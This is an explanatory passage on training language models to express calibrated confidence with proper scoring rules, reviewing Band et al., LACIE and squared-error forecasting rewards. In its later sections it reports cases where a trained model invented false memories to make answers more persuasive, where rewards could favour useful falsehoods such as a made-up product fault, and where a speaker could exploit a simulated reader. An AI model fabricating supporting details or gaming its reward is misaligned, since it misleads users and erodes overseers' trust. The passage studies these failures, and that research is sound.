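In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) applied a proper scoring rule to the forecasts people make after reading longer texts. They wanted these forecasts to be calibrated, so that answers readers give a 40% chance are right 40% of the time.

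The researchers turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph on the same subject and gave them to the speaker, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A reader saw the question and the paragraph, but not the answer, and assigned probabilities to possible answers. The speaker's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer, which is another strictly proper scoring rule. During the speaker's training, two small models stood in for the reader. One listed the answers mentioned in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. Both had already been trained and were kept fixed, so they could not learn to give the speaker's claims less weight.

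RL has little to reinforce if a model never expresses doubt. Band and colleagues therefore first had Llama write several paragraphs in response to each request, and had Anthropic's Claude 2 summarize them with confidence levels based on how often each claim appeared. If nine in ten paragraphs made the same claim, the summary would express about 90% confidence in it. They then trained Llama to imitate these summaries before starting RL.

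The researchers then tested the paragraphs on people and told them to ignore what they already knew about the answer. To calculate the calibration error, they grouped forecasts by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Readers' accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| RL that rewards correct answers | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Imitating summaries with confidence levels | 57.4% | 0.163 |
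| The same, followed by RL on readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

In the first row, accuracy and calibration error add up to 1, which means readers were almost always completely certain but right only 60% of the time. Training on forecasts hardly changed how often readers were right, and mainly helped them tell which answers to doubt.

Calibration alone would be a poor goal, because a model that is right 60% of the time would be calibrated if it expressed 60% confidence in every answer. Suppose half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. Saying 60% each time gives an average squared error of 0.24, while giving each answer its own probability gives 0.15. A proper scoring rule rewards the more specific probabilities, and Band and colleagues' model did learn to express a wide range of confidence.

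The benefit shrank on unfamiliar subjects. On biomedical questions, with a model as the reader, the calibration error was 0.342, well below the 0.620 for training on correct answers. Readers would still have been badly overconfident. Percentages are also easy for readers to interpret. Band and colleagues leave open whether people and models interpret vaguer phrases, such as "fairly sure", in the same way.

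### Training on acceptance and rejection

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) limited the listener to a simpler response, accepting or rejecting an answer. The speaker answered trivia questions without a sure way to tell whether it was right. The listener was a fixed model that saw the reply with the answer removed, so it had to judge by how confident the speaker sounded.

The training preferred replies in this order:

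1. a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects
2. a right answer that it rejects
3. a wrong answer that it accepts

Suppose these results are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the listener accepts confident answers and rejects hedged ones. If the speaker has probability p of being right, a confident answer is worth p on average and a hedged one 0.5 × p + (1 − p). The confident answer is therefore worth more only if p is above two thirds. If the speaker instead earned 1 for every accepted answer, a confident answer would always be worth more.

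The method also worked with people, although only five took part. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the participants knew. Participants accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from the original Mistral model but only 17 of 41 from the trained one. They accepted right answers about as often from both models (31 of 37 from the original and 30 of 37 from the trained one).

Part of the gain came from the model answering fewer questions. In automated tests, it declined to answer 25% of questions after training, up from 1%. On a benchmark about common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. A model trained only to prefer correct answers scored 0.39 for truthfulness.

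The listener accepts or rejects only the answer, so this reward does not discourage the speaker from inventing details that help a right answer get accepted. Before training, the model sometimes supported its answers with false memories, such as having learned about Pearl Harbor in school. After training, it dropped the memory in that example but added "Duh", and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this tone annoying.

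### Leaving the listener out

Several more recent methods score the probability that the speaker itself states. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one by Damani and colleagues, in which a model gives an answer and its confidence q. The reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states that chance honestly, it earns p² on average, so it should also look for the answer most likely to be right.

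With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer given with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would get a higher reward for being wrong on purpose. With the squared penalty, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the absurd one still earns 0.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared rewards for a model that forecasts events. A reward combining accuracy and squared error worked best. Rewarding accuracy alone led to poor calibration, and using squared error alone gave the model little guidance on hard questions.

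Events that have already happened are also harder to exploit than a simulated reader. Band and colleagues penalized their model for moving away from its earlier behavior, to keep it from exploiting the simulated reader's mistakes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which scores forecasts against real events, omits that penalty because it would create an incentive to report something other than the model's best estimate.

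These methods don't reward the speaker for influencing anyone. But they also don't check whether a listener understands the stated probability, or whether the rest of the message gives a different impression.

### Outcomes that stay hidden

All of these methods depend on somebody learning the truth, whether from product records, an answer key or later events, and real users often don't learn it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations in which people acted on false beliefs that an AI had endorsed, for example by ending relationships, moving house or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of the people it identified still held the belief afterward, so they would probably have given a favorable rating if asked in hindsight.

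Other users later regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. A company that relied on feedback within the chat would miss the rest, along with any harm that took years to appear.

A false statement can also go unnoticed when the outcome is good. If the chatbot in the dishwasher example had invented a fault in the $950 machine, the customer would have bought the suitable $770 one and received the highest possible score. A reward for one good decision can favor useful falsehoods like this one, as in the game with colored shapes.

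Scoring beliefs has a similar gap, since it covers only the beliefs the trainer asks about. Band and colleagues scored each paragraph on a single question, and the request for the paragraph largely revealed what that question was, so false statements about anything else didn't directly lower the speaker's reward. A trainer could narrow this gap by asking several factual questions that the speaker can't predict.
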